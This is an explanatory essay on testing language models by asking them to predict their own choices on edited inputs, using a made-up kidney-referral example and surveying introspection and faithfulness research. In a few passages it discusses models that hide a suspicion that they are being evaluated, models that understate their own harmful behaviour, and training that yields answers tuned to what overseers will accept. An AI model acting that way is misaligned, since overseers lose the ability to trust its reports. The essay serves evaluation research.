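# Counterfactual self-prediction as a test of what a language model believes

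## What the test is and what it is meant to show

Counterfactual self-prediction tests a large language model by asking it what it would have chosen if some part of its input had been different. The tester then gives the model that different input and checks whether the prediction was correct. In *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) called the ability to make such predictions "hypothetical consistency". Some researchers want to know whether they can use a model's account of itself as a warning about behavior nobody has tested. Others want to know whether a language model has beliefs and, if so, whether what it says about itself reports them.

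### The procedure

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. When the text ends in a decision, this process is a rule that turns an input into probabilities over actions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calls such a rule a policy and writes it π(d | c), the probability of decision d given c, where c is all the input the system receives. The observation is the part of the input that bears on the choice, whether documents, data, tool results or instructions. Because the policy gives probabilities, the same observation can lead to different actions on different runs, so "what the model would choose" is, strictly speaking, the rate at which it would choose each action.

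In an invented example, an AI assistant at a clinic reads patient charts and decides whether to refer each patient for a kidney disease test. One chart describes a 61-year-old woman with high blood pressure. It lists her blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, as 0.9 milligrams per deciliter. The self-prediction test has four steps.

1. Record a choice. The tester runs the chart thirty times. The assistant refers the patient in 3 runs and declines in 27.
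2. Edit the observation. The tester changes the creatinine value to 1.3 and leaves every other word alone.
3. Ask. The tester shows the model the original chart and asks whether it would have referred the patient had the value been 1.3. The model answers yes. That answer is its self-prediction.
4. Run the edited observation in a fresh context and compare. The assistant refers the patient in 24 runs out of 30. Those are its actual choices, and they bear the prediction out.

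A fresh context is a new run of the model that contains nothing from earlier questions or answers. It is easy to arrange because a language model starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of previous ones, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. The test requires a fresh context because a model whose earlier answer, "yes, I would refer her", appears above the edited chart may refer her just to be consistent, in which case the prediction would have caused the referral.

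Step 1 also matters because if the assistant had referred the patient in 24 of 30 runs at a creatinine of 0.9, a "yes" about 1.3 would not show whether the model knows how the lab value affects its choices.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models a real version of this decision in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They took patient profiles from a US national health survey and asked models whether to screen each patient for chronic kidney disease. The profile printed in the paper lists age, diabetes, body mass index and similar details, but no blood result, so it has no equivalent of the creatinine readings above.

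### Why the answer might bear on belief

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Nobody can directly look up an assistant's credence that a patient has kidney disease, but decision theorists since Frank Ramsey in the 1920s have worked out ways to infer credences from choices.

Suppose the clinic instructs the assistant to treat missing a case of kidney disease as nine times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test. Let p be the assistant's credence that the woman has the disease. Declining to refer her then has an expected loss of 9p, and referring her has an expected loss of 1 − p. Referral is better when 9p > 1 − p, or p > 0.1. An assistant that follows the instructions and declines at a creatinine of 0.9 acts as if its credence were below 0.1, and if it refers at 1.3, it acts as if its credence were above 0.1. Smolin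 and Wilder use the same conversion in their prompts, with a threshold of 1/(r + 1) when a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm.

A single choice shows only which side of a threshold the assistant's credence falls on. The way its choices change with the evidence shows much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* surveys formal theories in which describing someone's state of belief requires saying how they would revise their beliefs on learning something new, not just listing what they believe now. On that view, the assistant's belief about this patient consists partly in the fact that it would act one way at 0.9, another way at 1.3, and perhaps a third way if the chart also reported a normal urine test.

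Running the model on edited charts shows how its referrals change with each edit. In a self-prediction test, the model is asked to predict those changes itself. If its predictions are right over many edits, one explanation is that whatever drives the referrals also produces the predictions, in which case the model is in effect reporting its belief.

A model can also answer "yes" because it has learned from a medical textbook that clinicians tend to worry when creatinine rises. It would then give the same answer about any doctor or any other AI system.

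### Four claims that a good score might support

Discussions of self-prediction often slide between four claims:

1. The model's self-predictions are accurate.
2. They are accurate about this model, and not only about AI models in general.
3. The model's self-predictions, its stated probabilities and its actual choices all fit a single belief.
4. The model has that belief.

Accuracy is the easiest of these to establish but can be the least informative. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured twelve models on nine behavioral evaluations, such as caving to a user's pushback and lying under pressure, and asked the models to predict their own rates. When the models saw the exact test items, their predictions correlated with their behavior at +0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When they predicted the behavior of "capable AI agents in general" from the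 same items, the correlation was +0.28, so their modest accuracy did not depend on being asked about themselves. Kidney referrals may turn out differently, because the paper found that models understate their own harmful behavior, and referral decisions are less likely to involve such behavior. The paper also scored predictions of rates across many situations rather than predictions of the effect of one edit. Still, the result is reason enough not to treat an accurate prediction as self-knowledge.

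The predictions show self-knowledge only if they are right in cases where models differ. For example, one assistant might start referring patients like this woman at a creatinine of 1.1, and another at 1.5. A prediction based only on general knowledge of how AI systems treat kidney patients would be the same for both assistants at 1.3, so it would be wrong about one of them. Changing the creatinine to 4.0 would not distinguish self-knowledge from general knowledge, because both assistants would refer her.

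Even a prediction that fits only this model may not depend on private information. Someone who had read a few hundred of the cautious assistant's past referrals could predict its behavior well. Privileged access is a stronger idea, which requires that a model can use information about itself that an equally informed outsider cannot. The term comes from the philosophy of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised in November 2026) ties it to the ideas that knowledge of one's own mind is especially secure and that one gets it by a method nobody else can use. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a model's way of finding out about its internal states as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. A model that prompts itself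 and studies the output fails this test, because a third party can do the same thing with no more computation.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, reported that models trained to predict their own behavior beat outsiders trained on the same records. Such an advantage would not settle whether the model has any view of its own beliefs. *Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check* (2026) points to self-simulation, in which a model answers a question about its own choice by internally working out what it would choose. Asked about the chart with 1.3, the assistant would process the case as if it were real, arrive at "refer" and give that as its answer. An outsider cannot do this, but the model can do it without representing any of its own states. The tester learns roughly what running the edited chart would have shown.

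An accurate self-prediction doesn't show that a single belief explains everything a model says and does. Yamin and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a model's stated probability, the number it gives when asked how likely something is, may not reflect whatever governs its decisions. For example, an assistant might put the chance of disease at 3 percent, refer the patient even though the threshold for referral is 10 percent, and correctly predict that it would. No single credence explains both the stated probability and the referral. The assistant may refer every patient whose lab value carries a warning flag, and have learned that it does.

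Smolin and Wilder tested for this kind of fit by giving each model sixteen prompts about each of 500 patients. Some asked for the probability of disease, and others asked for a screening decision under various thresholds, costs and betting odds. They assumed that one hidden number per patient, between 0 and 1, underlay all sixteen answers. They inferred this number from a model's probability reports and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the same in reverse. For highly capable models, in this setting and two others, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. This is good evidence that a model's stated probabilities and choices can be consistent in the way a belief would make them. The experiment did not test whether the same number could also explain a model's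 self-predictions.

Smolin and Wilder grant that a skeptic could accept all of their results without concluding that the model believes the patient is probably ill. How far the results support that conclusion depends on what a belief is. Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if treating it as a rational holder of that belief predicts its actions well enough, so for them a close fit is nearly sufficient. Herrmann and Levinstein also require an internal marker of truth or confidence that the model uses to work out what to say.

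### Why ask when one can run the input

An obvious objection to the test is that anyone who can carry out step 4 doesn't need step 3. If the clinic wants to know what its assistant would do at a creatinine of 1.3, it can enter that value and look at the response.

In the kidney chart example, it is better to run the altered chart through the model than to ask the model what it would have said. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system for editing prompts and measuring the effect. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, they say that doing well on their test is not useful in itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation*, a 2026 paper on bias and sycophancy, reports that models are bad at estimating what they would have decided on different information. Its remedy is to let a model send the altered prompt to a copy of itself and read the result.

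The defense of the test is that cases we can check stand in for cases that nobody can run. In an early version of this argument, Perez and Long's *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) proposed training models on questions about themselves that have known answers, in the hope that the skill would carry over to questions without known answers, such as whether a model has desires or feels pain. Blandfort and Pawar give a more everyday example, long tasks that involve tools and several parties, which are expensive to build and hard to measure faithfully. Another, from Karvonen and colleagues, is a model that suspects it is being evaluated and never says so. In the clinic case, we would want to know whether the assistant would have referred the woman if it had believed she was a real patient. We could not find out by writing "this is a real patient" on the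 chart, because that sentence may itself make the model suspicious.

Watching what the model does elsewhere cannot always fill such gaps. Bellot and colleagues construct a medical AI that has learned exactly what each of two treatments does for its usual patients, and then ask which treatment it would pick for patients on a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different internal models of the world fit all the records an observer could collect from the usual patients, no matter how many. For the new patients, the treatments have average benefits of 0.2 and 0.8 under one internal model and 0.8 and 0.4 under the other, so the AI would choose opposite treatments. A trustworthy answer from the AI itself could settle which one it would choose. Testing its self-predictions on charts that one can run is meant to show whether its answers deserve that trust.

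*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that limits how much trust carries over. Suppose developers train a system to say whether code is correct, and an engineer marks its answers without ever making a mistake. The system can earn full marks either by saying whether the code is correct or by saying what the engineer will conclude. These two rules give different answers only when the code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. According to the theorem, if a training method does not favor any of the equally capable systems, and the engineer would make mistakes on some cases outside training, the method may produce a system that follows the engineer's judgment.

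The theorem is about training, and it establishes a risk, though not how often the bad outcome occurs. But a test that scores only answers has the same problem, because it can't distinguish two ways of producing them. A model might answer questions about edited charts by working out what it would do, or by working out what the tester will end up accepting. Both methods give the same answer whenever the tester can run the model on the edited chart. They may give different answers to the question about the real patient, where the tester can only judge whether an answer is plausible.

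Psychologists face a version of this with people. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls it the problem of calibration. We can identify some mental states only through introspection, so we have to judge introspection partly by its own results and by how well they agree with other evidence. Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a tester can rerun a model's decision thousands of times with a single fact changed, which nobody can do with a person.

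The stand-in defense is strongest for situations that are difficult but possible to build. A tester can build a few of them and check whether the model predicts its own behavior as accurately there as it does on simple edits. The defense is weakest where no run could show whether the model's prediction is right. In those cases, a poor score on ordinary charts is a strong reason to disregard what the model says about itself, since a model that cannot tell how a blood value changes its decisions is unlikely to do better with an unspoken suspicion. A good score is weaker evidence for trusting what the model says. Karvonen and colleagues state the main caveat, which is that the stand-in is only as good as the resemblance between the influences a tester can check by editing a prompt and the influences the tester wants to know about.

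## Choosing a decision and changing what the model observes

### A decision that depends on the proposition

A choice can reveal a credence only if the best action depends on whether the proposition is true. Referring the woman for a kidney disease test meets this condition, because the test is a waste if she is healthy. Advising her to keep her blood pressure down does not meet it, because that is good advice either way. Smolin and Wilder used a decision that meets the condition from the party game Werewolf, in which one player is secretly the werewolf. They asked models whether they would vote to eliminate a particular player if it were the last round.

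The decision also has to be close enough for the edit to change it. Suppose an edit raises the assistant's credence from 0.15 to 0.40 while the threshold for referral is 0.10. The assistant refers the patient both times, so the edit appears to have had no effect. The tester can fix this by changing the stated costs. If a missed case is only twice as bad as an unnecessary test, the threshold is one third, which lies between the two credences.

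### Kinds of edit

The table shows the main kinds of edit applied to the kidney chart. The last column gives the expected effect if the assistant's referrals depend on a credence that the patient has kidney disease.

| Edit | Example | Expected effect on referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Change a piece of evidence | Creatinine goes from 0.9 to 1.3 | Rise |
| Remove a piece of evidence | Delete the line about high blood pressure | Fall |
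| Add a cue or hint | Add "The nurse suspects kidney disease" | Rise, if the nurse's opinion is worth something |
| Swap an irrelevant attribute | Move the appointment from Tuesday to Thursday | None |
| Change the payoffs | A miss becomes 19 times as bad as an unnecessary test, up from 9 | Rise, with no change in credence |

Removing evidence is difficult because its absence can also be evidence. A chart with no creatinine value may suggest that an earlier doctor saw no reason to measure it, which is weak evidence of health. A chart that reads "creatinine: unknown" might instead suggest a lost sample. Replacing the value with a different one avoids this problem.

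### Separating belief from preference

If the assistant refers the woman, it may think she is probably ill, or it may think she is probably healthy but be very averse to missing a case. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) notes that different combinations of probabilities and losses can explain the same choice.

To tell these apart, the tester runs every version of the evidence with every version of the payoffs. Smolin and Wilder used four cost ratios, which give thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 percent. Suppose the assistant's credence is 8 percent at a creatinine of 0.9 and 25 percent at 1.3, and it follows the instructions about cost exactly.

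| Cost of a miss, relative to an unnecessary test | Threshold | Creatinine 0.9 | Creatinine 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | Decline | Decline |
| 4 | 20% | Decline | Refer |
| 9 | 10% | Decline | Refer |
| 19 | 5% | Refer | Refer |

An assistant that followed a fixed rule about creatinine would make the same choice in every row of a column. If it based its choice only on the stated costs, the choice in each row would be the same in both columns.

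The tester can also use the grid to measure how far the evidence moved the credence. Referral is better when the odds of disease, p/(1 − p), exceed 1/r, where r is the cost ratio. With finer steps in r, the tester might find that the assistant starts referring at a ratio of 12 when creatinine is 0.9 and at a ratio of 3 when it is 1.3. The implied odds are then 1/12 and 1/3, so the edit multiplied the odds by four.

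That factor of four holds even if the assistant has preferences of its own. Suppose it counts every miss as k times worse than it was told. It then refers when the odds exceed 1/(kr), and k cancels when the tester divides one switching point by the other. But the tester cannot determine the credences themselves from the choices alone. An assistant that switches at 12 and 3 might have credences of 0.08 and 0.25 and weigh misses as instructed, or have credences of 0.04 and 0.14 and count every miss double.

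Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, studied a case in which a preference could be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. In an earlier test on written medical cases, the consumer service ChatGPT Health had sent only about 48 percent of true emergencies to the emergency department. Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, for the probability of an emergency and for a recommendation, in separate contexts. Its probabilities ranked emergencies above other cases at least 95 percent of the time. When they told it that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50 percent, with no increase in unnecessary visits. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from how the system weighed the two errors. This doesn't explain all of it, because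 the service caught fewer emergencies than the model's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of unnecessary visits.

Payoff edits work only on models that respond to them. Yamin and colleagues tried seven cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5.4 followed them closely. GPT-5-mini barely responded to them when it answered with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but by less than instructed, especially at the extremes. For a model that adjusts too little, k changes with the stated ratio and no longer cancels. If the model treats a stated ratio of 12 as about 3.5 and a stated ratio of 3 as about 1.7, the creatinine edit only doubled the odds.

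The wording of the payoffs can also affect a model's choice. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, weaker models often needed a higher credence to take a bet than to make the equivalent choice when the prompt gave a threshold or error costs. GPT-5.6 Terra showed little of this difference. A tester who compares two charts should therefore state the costs in the same words for both.

### Unrelated evidence and cosmetic controls

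Suppose that referrals rise with creatinine at every cost ratio that leaves room for an increase. The assistant may have a credence about kidney disease, or only a rule about creatinine that takes costs into account. To find out which, the tester can leave creatinine at 0.9 and add another finding, such as protein in the urine, an ultrasound showing shrunken kidneys, or a brother on dialysis. These findings have little in common except that they bear on kidney disease. If each raises referrals, and a normal urine test partly offsets a high creatinine, a single credence explains the pattern better than a separate rule for each finding.

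If protein in the urine also multiplies the odds by four, it should lower the switching point from 12 to 3, as the creatinine edit did. If the two findings are independent given whether she has the disease, together they should multiply the odds by sixteen and lower the switching point to 0.75. The assistant would then refer her even if an unnecessary test were somewhat worse than a miss.

Smolin and Wilder have some evidence that one hidden number per case is enough, since allowing two did not detectably improve their predictions of what models would say and choose. But they compared many different cases and did not edit the evidence within a single case.

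The pieces of evidence have to be separate. Laboratories often report an estimated filtration rate, which they calculate from creatinine, age and sex. Changing this rate along with creatinine does not add a second piece of evidence, and changing creatinine alone makes the chart inconsistent. Age is also a poor choice because an older patient is more likely to have kidney disease but may gain less from an early diagnosis, so changing it affects both the credence and the payoffs.

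Cosmetic edits serve as controls. If moving the appointment to Thursday changes the referral rate as much as raising the creatinine does, the model may only be reacting to any change in its input. Cosmetic edits also expose a model that answers "yes" whenever someone asks whether an edit would change its choice. Harder controls use changes that look important but turn out not to affect the model's choice. Karvonen and colleagues take theirs from hypotheses that their investigating model selected for testing and that then failed.

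Deciding which edits are cosmetic takes some medical knowledge. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) changes the gender, style and format of clinical descriptions to see whether models and human clinicians react alike, and it warns that some rewrites can hide or play down clinical information. On the kidney chart, changing "woman" to "man" changes the evidence, because men have more muscle on average and so produce more creatinine, which makes a reading of 1.3 less worrying in a man.

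### Planted hints, inserted words and edited concepts

Most earlier studies that edited inputs like this tested whether models explain their answers honestly, but a self-prediction test needs much the same kind of edits. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues edited questions to include text that pointed toward a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the models' answers shifted and their written reasoning never mentioned the added text. Later studies added cues such as a professor's opinion about the right answer.

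Hints are easy to add and remove, and the tester knows exactly what changed. Karvonen and colleagues object that the method covers only one known feature of the input and one kind of response. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that such tests stop being informative as better models stop being swayed by hints. The results can also be hard to interpret as a test of belief, because a model that moves toward a professor's opinion may be sensibly treating it as evidence or may be trying to please whoever wrote the prompt. To help tell these apart on the kidney chart, a tester could attribute the same remark first to a kidney specialist who examined the woman and then to a billing clerk. If both versions raise referrals equally, the assistant is probably not treating the remark as evidence.

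In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues inserted words into the text given to a system. One method put a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb, and another used a small model trained to write insertions that would change the answer. In one item, the system had to say how the sentence "A tall person in a suit" related to a description of a man in a black suit. When "blue" was inserted before "suit", the system changed its answer, but its explanation did not mention the color. With up to sixteen tries per item, random words changed the answer in 34 to 52 percent of cases, depending on the system and the task.

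But many of these insertions make little sense, producing phrases such as "semi-formal drummer" and "Nobody ardently hates paying taxes". Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that their insertions can be incoherent, and that a new word may change the model's decision by drawing its attention to another part of the text. A model's failure to predict the effect of an incoherent insertion would be weak evidence of what it believes.

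In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) edited whole concepts by having GPT-4o list the concepts in a question, such as the ages of two job applicants, and then rewrite the question with one concept replaced or removed. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man for a nursing job in 74 percent of 100 runs. When they swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70 percent. Its explanations never mentioned gender.

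This is the closest precedent for the edits in a self-prediction test. Matton and colleagues checked 50 edited questions from each of two sets by hand and found faults in 6 percent of the social bias questions and 10 percent of the medical ones. One edit deleted an ultrasound finding from a question that went on to ask about "this adnexal mass". Another removed the word "man" but left "he" further down. Some concepts could not be edited separately, such as a patient's symptoms and the reason for the visit. An edit can also leave traces of a concept, as when it removes a person's race but keeps a name that suggests it.

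How much to change is a separate problem. For the medical questions, Matton and colleagues only removed concepts, because they could not judge whether a small change in a measurement meant anything. Mayne and colleagues think changing one concept at a time is too little, because it misses how concepts interact. They also warn against changing too much. If a model has compared the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, asking it to compare a pea and a dollar bill tests whether the predictor knows what the model thinks a dollar bill weighs. Their solution is to take both versions of a case from real data tables.

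Single edits are still the place to start when testing belief, because if an edit changes two things, the experimenter can't tell which one mattered. The experimenter can then test for interactions by running the model with the high creatinine alone, with the urine protein alone, and with both. It also helps to have someone else write the same edit from a short description. Karvonen and colleagues did this with a second AI agent, and about 90 percent of their edits had the same effect when rewritten.

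### Measuring the effect by resampling

As in the clinic example, the tester measures an edit's true effect by comparing how often the model gives a particular answer over repeated runs of the original and the edited input. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a small piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. When they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

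If the model reasons before it answers, each run needs newly generated reasoning, because reusing the same reasoning would hide some of the variation in the answers. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates came from differences in the reasoning. If the model answers yes or no immediately, a tester with access to its token probabilities doesn't need to sample. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* used those probabilities to measure the effect of removing race and gender from a case.

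A rate p measured over n runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 30 runs and a rate near 50 percent, that is √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of √(9² + 9²), or about 13 points. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors each way, so an observed difference under about 25 points could be due to chance.

The kidney referrals rose from 3 in 30 runs to 24 in 30. That is a difference of 70 points with a margin of error of about 18, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 10 runs of each input and rates near 50 percent, the margin would be about 44 points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 190 runs of each input.

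Trying many edits can cause two further errors. First, among 40 cosmetic edits with no effect, about two will pass the 25-point mark by chance if the rates are near 50 percent. Second, all the edits to one chart are compared with the same original. If its 30 runs happen to come out 10 points too low, every edit will seem to raise referrals by 10 points more than it does. Running the original 100 times or more reduces this error and takes little extra compute.

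Two labels for edits, "changes the choice" and "does not", are too few. Suppose the assistant refers the patient in 14 of 30 runs on the original chart and 18 of 30 on the edited one. The difference is 13 percentage points, with an interval from about −12 to +38, so the edit may have no effect or a large one. Labeling it "does not change the choice" would treat an uncertain result as evidence of no effect, and might cause a correct self-prediction to be marked wrong. Such edits need more runs or have to be left out, which is why Karvonen and colleagues use only edits that shift the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15.

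The tester also has to decide what counts as a change. An edit that lowers the referral rate from 55 to 45 percent reverses the assistant's most common choice, while one that lowers it from 95 to 60 percent has a much larger effect but leaves the most common choice the same. A model asked whether its choice "would change" could reasonably answer yes or no in both cases, so the tester has to specify in the question whether "change" means a different most common choice or a shift in how often the model makes each choice.

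## Asking the model what it would do

Once the tester has measured the effect of an edit, the model has to predict it. The tester needs to word the question carefully, because a model can answer some versions correctly without predicting anything about itself.

### Before or after the choice

With the kidney chart, the tester could ask what the assistant would do if the creatinine were 1.3 either before or after it decides on the original chart. The order makes no difference if the tester asks each question in a fresh context, because the assistant can't see its earlier answer.

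If the context contains the original chart, the assistant's reply of "decline" and then the question about a lab value of 1.3, the model only has to predict whether the edit changes the original choice. But the reply is also evidence about the assistant's habits that any reader could use. A model that has just declined may also defend that decision and underestimate how easily a new lab value would reverse it. If the tester leaves the reply out, the model has to predict the edited choice from the chart alone. Asking both ways shows how much the visible reply improves or worsens the prediction.

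### Written reasoning

If the model can write out its reasoning before it predicts, it may work through the edited chart, reach a decision and report that as its prediction. The prediction is then likely to be right because it is in effect another run of the edited chart, and two such runs usually agree. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) therefore forbid written reasoning when they ask models to predict their own behavior.

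The model can still work out the decision internally, but with much less computation. This matters most when the assistant normally reasons at length before deciding, because the model must then predict in one word where a page or two of reasoning will lead. If the tester also turns reasoning off for the actual choices, the prediction and the choice come from nearly the same brief computation, so their agreement is less impressive.

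### Yes or no, a choice between options, or a rate

The assistant referred the woman in 24 of 30 runs at a creatinine of 1.3. The tester could ask the assistant to predict this in several ways.

| Form | Question | Right answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Would you refer her? | Yes | A model that always says yes is often right |
| Forced choice | Would you refer her, decline, or repeat the blood test? | Refer | The options can give the answer away |
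| Rate | In how many of 100 runs would you refer her? | About 80 | The model may be bad at putting numbers on things |

A rate carries the most information. "Yes" would be equally correct whether the assistant had referred her in 16 of 30 runs or in all 30. Rates also let the tester separate two kinds of error. Suppose the model predicts that it would refer her 40 percent of the time at 0.9 and 90 percent of the time at 1.3, when the true rates are 10 and 80 percent. It has overestimated how often it refers patients, but it has predicted a rise of 50 points when the actual rise was 70. Yes/no questions would have missed both errors, because the model would have answered correctly both times.

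### The trouble with "suppose"

A tester might ask, "Suppose her creatinine were 1.3. Would you refer her?" A model can answer correctly by ignoring the word "suppose", treating the case as real and outputting its decision to refer her.

A model can meet Chen and colleagues' definition of hypothetical consistency without any self-knowledge. The definition requires a model to respond in the same way to a prompt and to a question about what its response to that prompt would be. They prove that any model that always gives equivalent answers to equivalent prompts has this property. They don't need to assume self-knowledge in the proof, because they treat the hypothetical question as a paraphrase of the direct one. A model that ignored the hypothetical wording and answered the rest of the question would get a perfect score.

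The tester can avoid this by asking about a property of the output instead of the output itself. For example, if the assistant replies to each chart with the single word "refer" or "decline", the tester can ask whether its reply would end in a vowel. A model that ignored the word "suppose" would output "refer", which doesn't answer the question. To reach the right answer, "no", the model has to determine which word it would output and then how that word ends. Binder and colleagues based their training experiments on questions of this kind.

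The model may still answer a property question by self-simulation, so the question only rules out that the model failed to recognize it as hypothetical. The extra step also adds ways to fail. A model might correctly predict that it would refer the woman but get the spelling wrong, which the tester can check by asking separately whether "refer" ends in a vowel. Blandfort and Pawar tested four recent open models before training them on property questions and found that the models correctly predicted their own behavior on single prompts 34 to 62 percent of the time.

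For yes/no decisions, the tester can also ask whether the decision would change, as long as the assistant refers some of the patients on their original charts. If it refers a man at a creatinine of 1.6 but not at 0.9, the right answer to "Would your decision change if the value were 0.9?" is yes. A model that only decided whether to refer him based on the edited chart would answer no. The tester can't detect this mistake with the woman's chart, because the correct answer is yes both to whether the assistant would refer her after the edit and to whether its decision would change.

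### Recognizing one's own words

Between August 2022 and June 2023, Chen and colleagues tested four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. They gave each model the openings of 400 Wikipedia articles and 400 everyday conversations and recorded how it continued them. They then asked the model to pick its own continuation from five options. The other four were the continuations written by the three other models and the next words of the original text. In one item, about a quilt covered in autographs, the largest model had continued with "notable figures whose" and had to choose this over options such as "famous quilts include".

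Guessing would give 20 percent, and the three smaller models did about that well. The largest, davinci-003, reached 26 to 31 percent on Wikipedia and 30 to 37 percent on the conversations. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 reached 59.9 percent on the conversations when the options were six words long.

These models are now obsolete, but the failure of three of the four is striking because they could have scored well without reasoning about themselves. A model's own continuation is roughly the text to which it assigns the highest probability, so it only had to pick the most probable option. GPT-4 did better, but its score should count for somewhat less because three of the other options came from much weaker models, and it may have recognized the better writing.

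Rudolf Laine and colleagues later tested models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that several did fairly well at predicting their outputs. But when two decision rules fitted a scenario equally well, every model predicted which rule it would use only slightly better than chance. The second result matters more for a test of belief, because general competence isn't enough to predict which of two equally good rules a particular model will follow.

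### Predicting whether one will be right

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Behave as Claimed?*, came closer to the counterfactual format. They gave a model five worked examples followed by a math or trivia question, and asked whether it could still answer correctly if they removed, say, the last example. They then removed the example and checked. On average, the models' claims were correct 52 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 did best, at about 83 percent.

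But the question is whether the model will be correct, not what it will choose. An assistant might be certain it would refer the woman without knowing whether she is ill. The edit also barely changed the model's accuracy. Llama3-8B solved 44 percent of the math problems with five examples and 46 percent with four, so the question was in effect whether it could solve the problem at all.

The scores are also hard to interpret because some models gave the same answer nearly every time. Mistral-7B predicted that it would get every math problem right without the last example, and its score of 0.38 was almost exactly the share of problems it solved. Llama3-8B almost never predicted that it would be right, and its score of 0.54 was close to the share it failed. Neither model was distinguishing one problem from another. GPT-4.1 did not repeat one answer in this way, but its figures imply that it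 solved at most about two thirds of the problems, which is oddly low for grade-school math. A tester who uses yes/no questions should report how often the model answers yes, and should include about as many cases where the right answer is no as cases where it is yes.

### Predicting words and considered judgments

Naphade and colleagues asked ten models to predict a particular word near the start of their own reply to a creative writing request. Accuracy ranged from 38 percent for Hermes 4 405B to 60 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. Asking for the second or third word is a property question because the model has to look past the beginning of its reply. A model can produce the first word by simply starting to reply, so asking for that word isn't a property question. Stories also tend to open with stock phrases, so some of these words may be easy for anyone to guess.

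Their other self-prediction task has a cleverer way to check whether a model ignores the hypothetical. It uses 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions, on which three AI judges had disagreed. A model first reasons through each dilemma ten times and gives the probability that it would take each action. In separate runs without written reasoning, it either gives its immediate judgment or predicts what it will conclude after reasoning. A model that ignored the hypothetical would give its immediate judgment both times, so that judgment serves as a baseline for the predictions. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer than its immediate judgments to the conclusions it reached after reasoning.

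This is the best evidence here that an untrained model can anticipate its own reasoning, but GPT-5.2 could have improved its score just by becoming more cautious when asked for a prediction, with no idea where its reasoning would lead. Naphade and colleagues measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows quickly when one gives a low probability to an outcome that is fairly likely under the other. Suppose the model's reasoned conclusion gives action A a probability of 60 percent. An immediate judgment of 95 percent then has a divergence of 0.56, while a guess of 50 percent has a divergence of only 0.02. A stricter check would count how often the prediction favors the same action as the reasoned conclusion in dilemmas where the immediate judgment favors a different one.

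### Using a prediction without stating it

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests whether language models can act on a prediction, rather than asking them to state one. Models are trained on a great deal of human introspection and can imitate it.

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model answers a multiple-choice question. The tester then shows it the same question in a fresh context, says its earlier answer was wrong without revealing that answer, and asks for a different one. To comply reliably, the model has to work out what it would have answered and choose something else.

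Some answers will change just because the prompt is different. Ackerman measures this with a neutral prompt, telling the model that its earlier response "was lost in transmission" and asking it to choose again. Suppose a model changes 15 percent of its answers after the neutral prompt and 40 percent when told it was wrong. The increase is 25 points out of a possible 85, for a score of 29 percent. The best models scored about half the maximum.

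A model could also raise its score by guessing at random, choosing an option it finds implausible, or answering more erratically. Random guessing does not fit the results, because nearly all of the models beat chance on questions they had first got wrong. A preference for implausible options does not explain GPT-4.1's results either. An earlier report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know...*, found that when GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it moved to its original second choice 57 percent of the time on science questions and 71 percent on factual ones. A random pick from the three remaining options would do so 33 percent of the time. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 spread their probabilities more widely in the game, so erratic answering may account for their scores. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both sets of questions.

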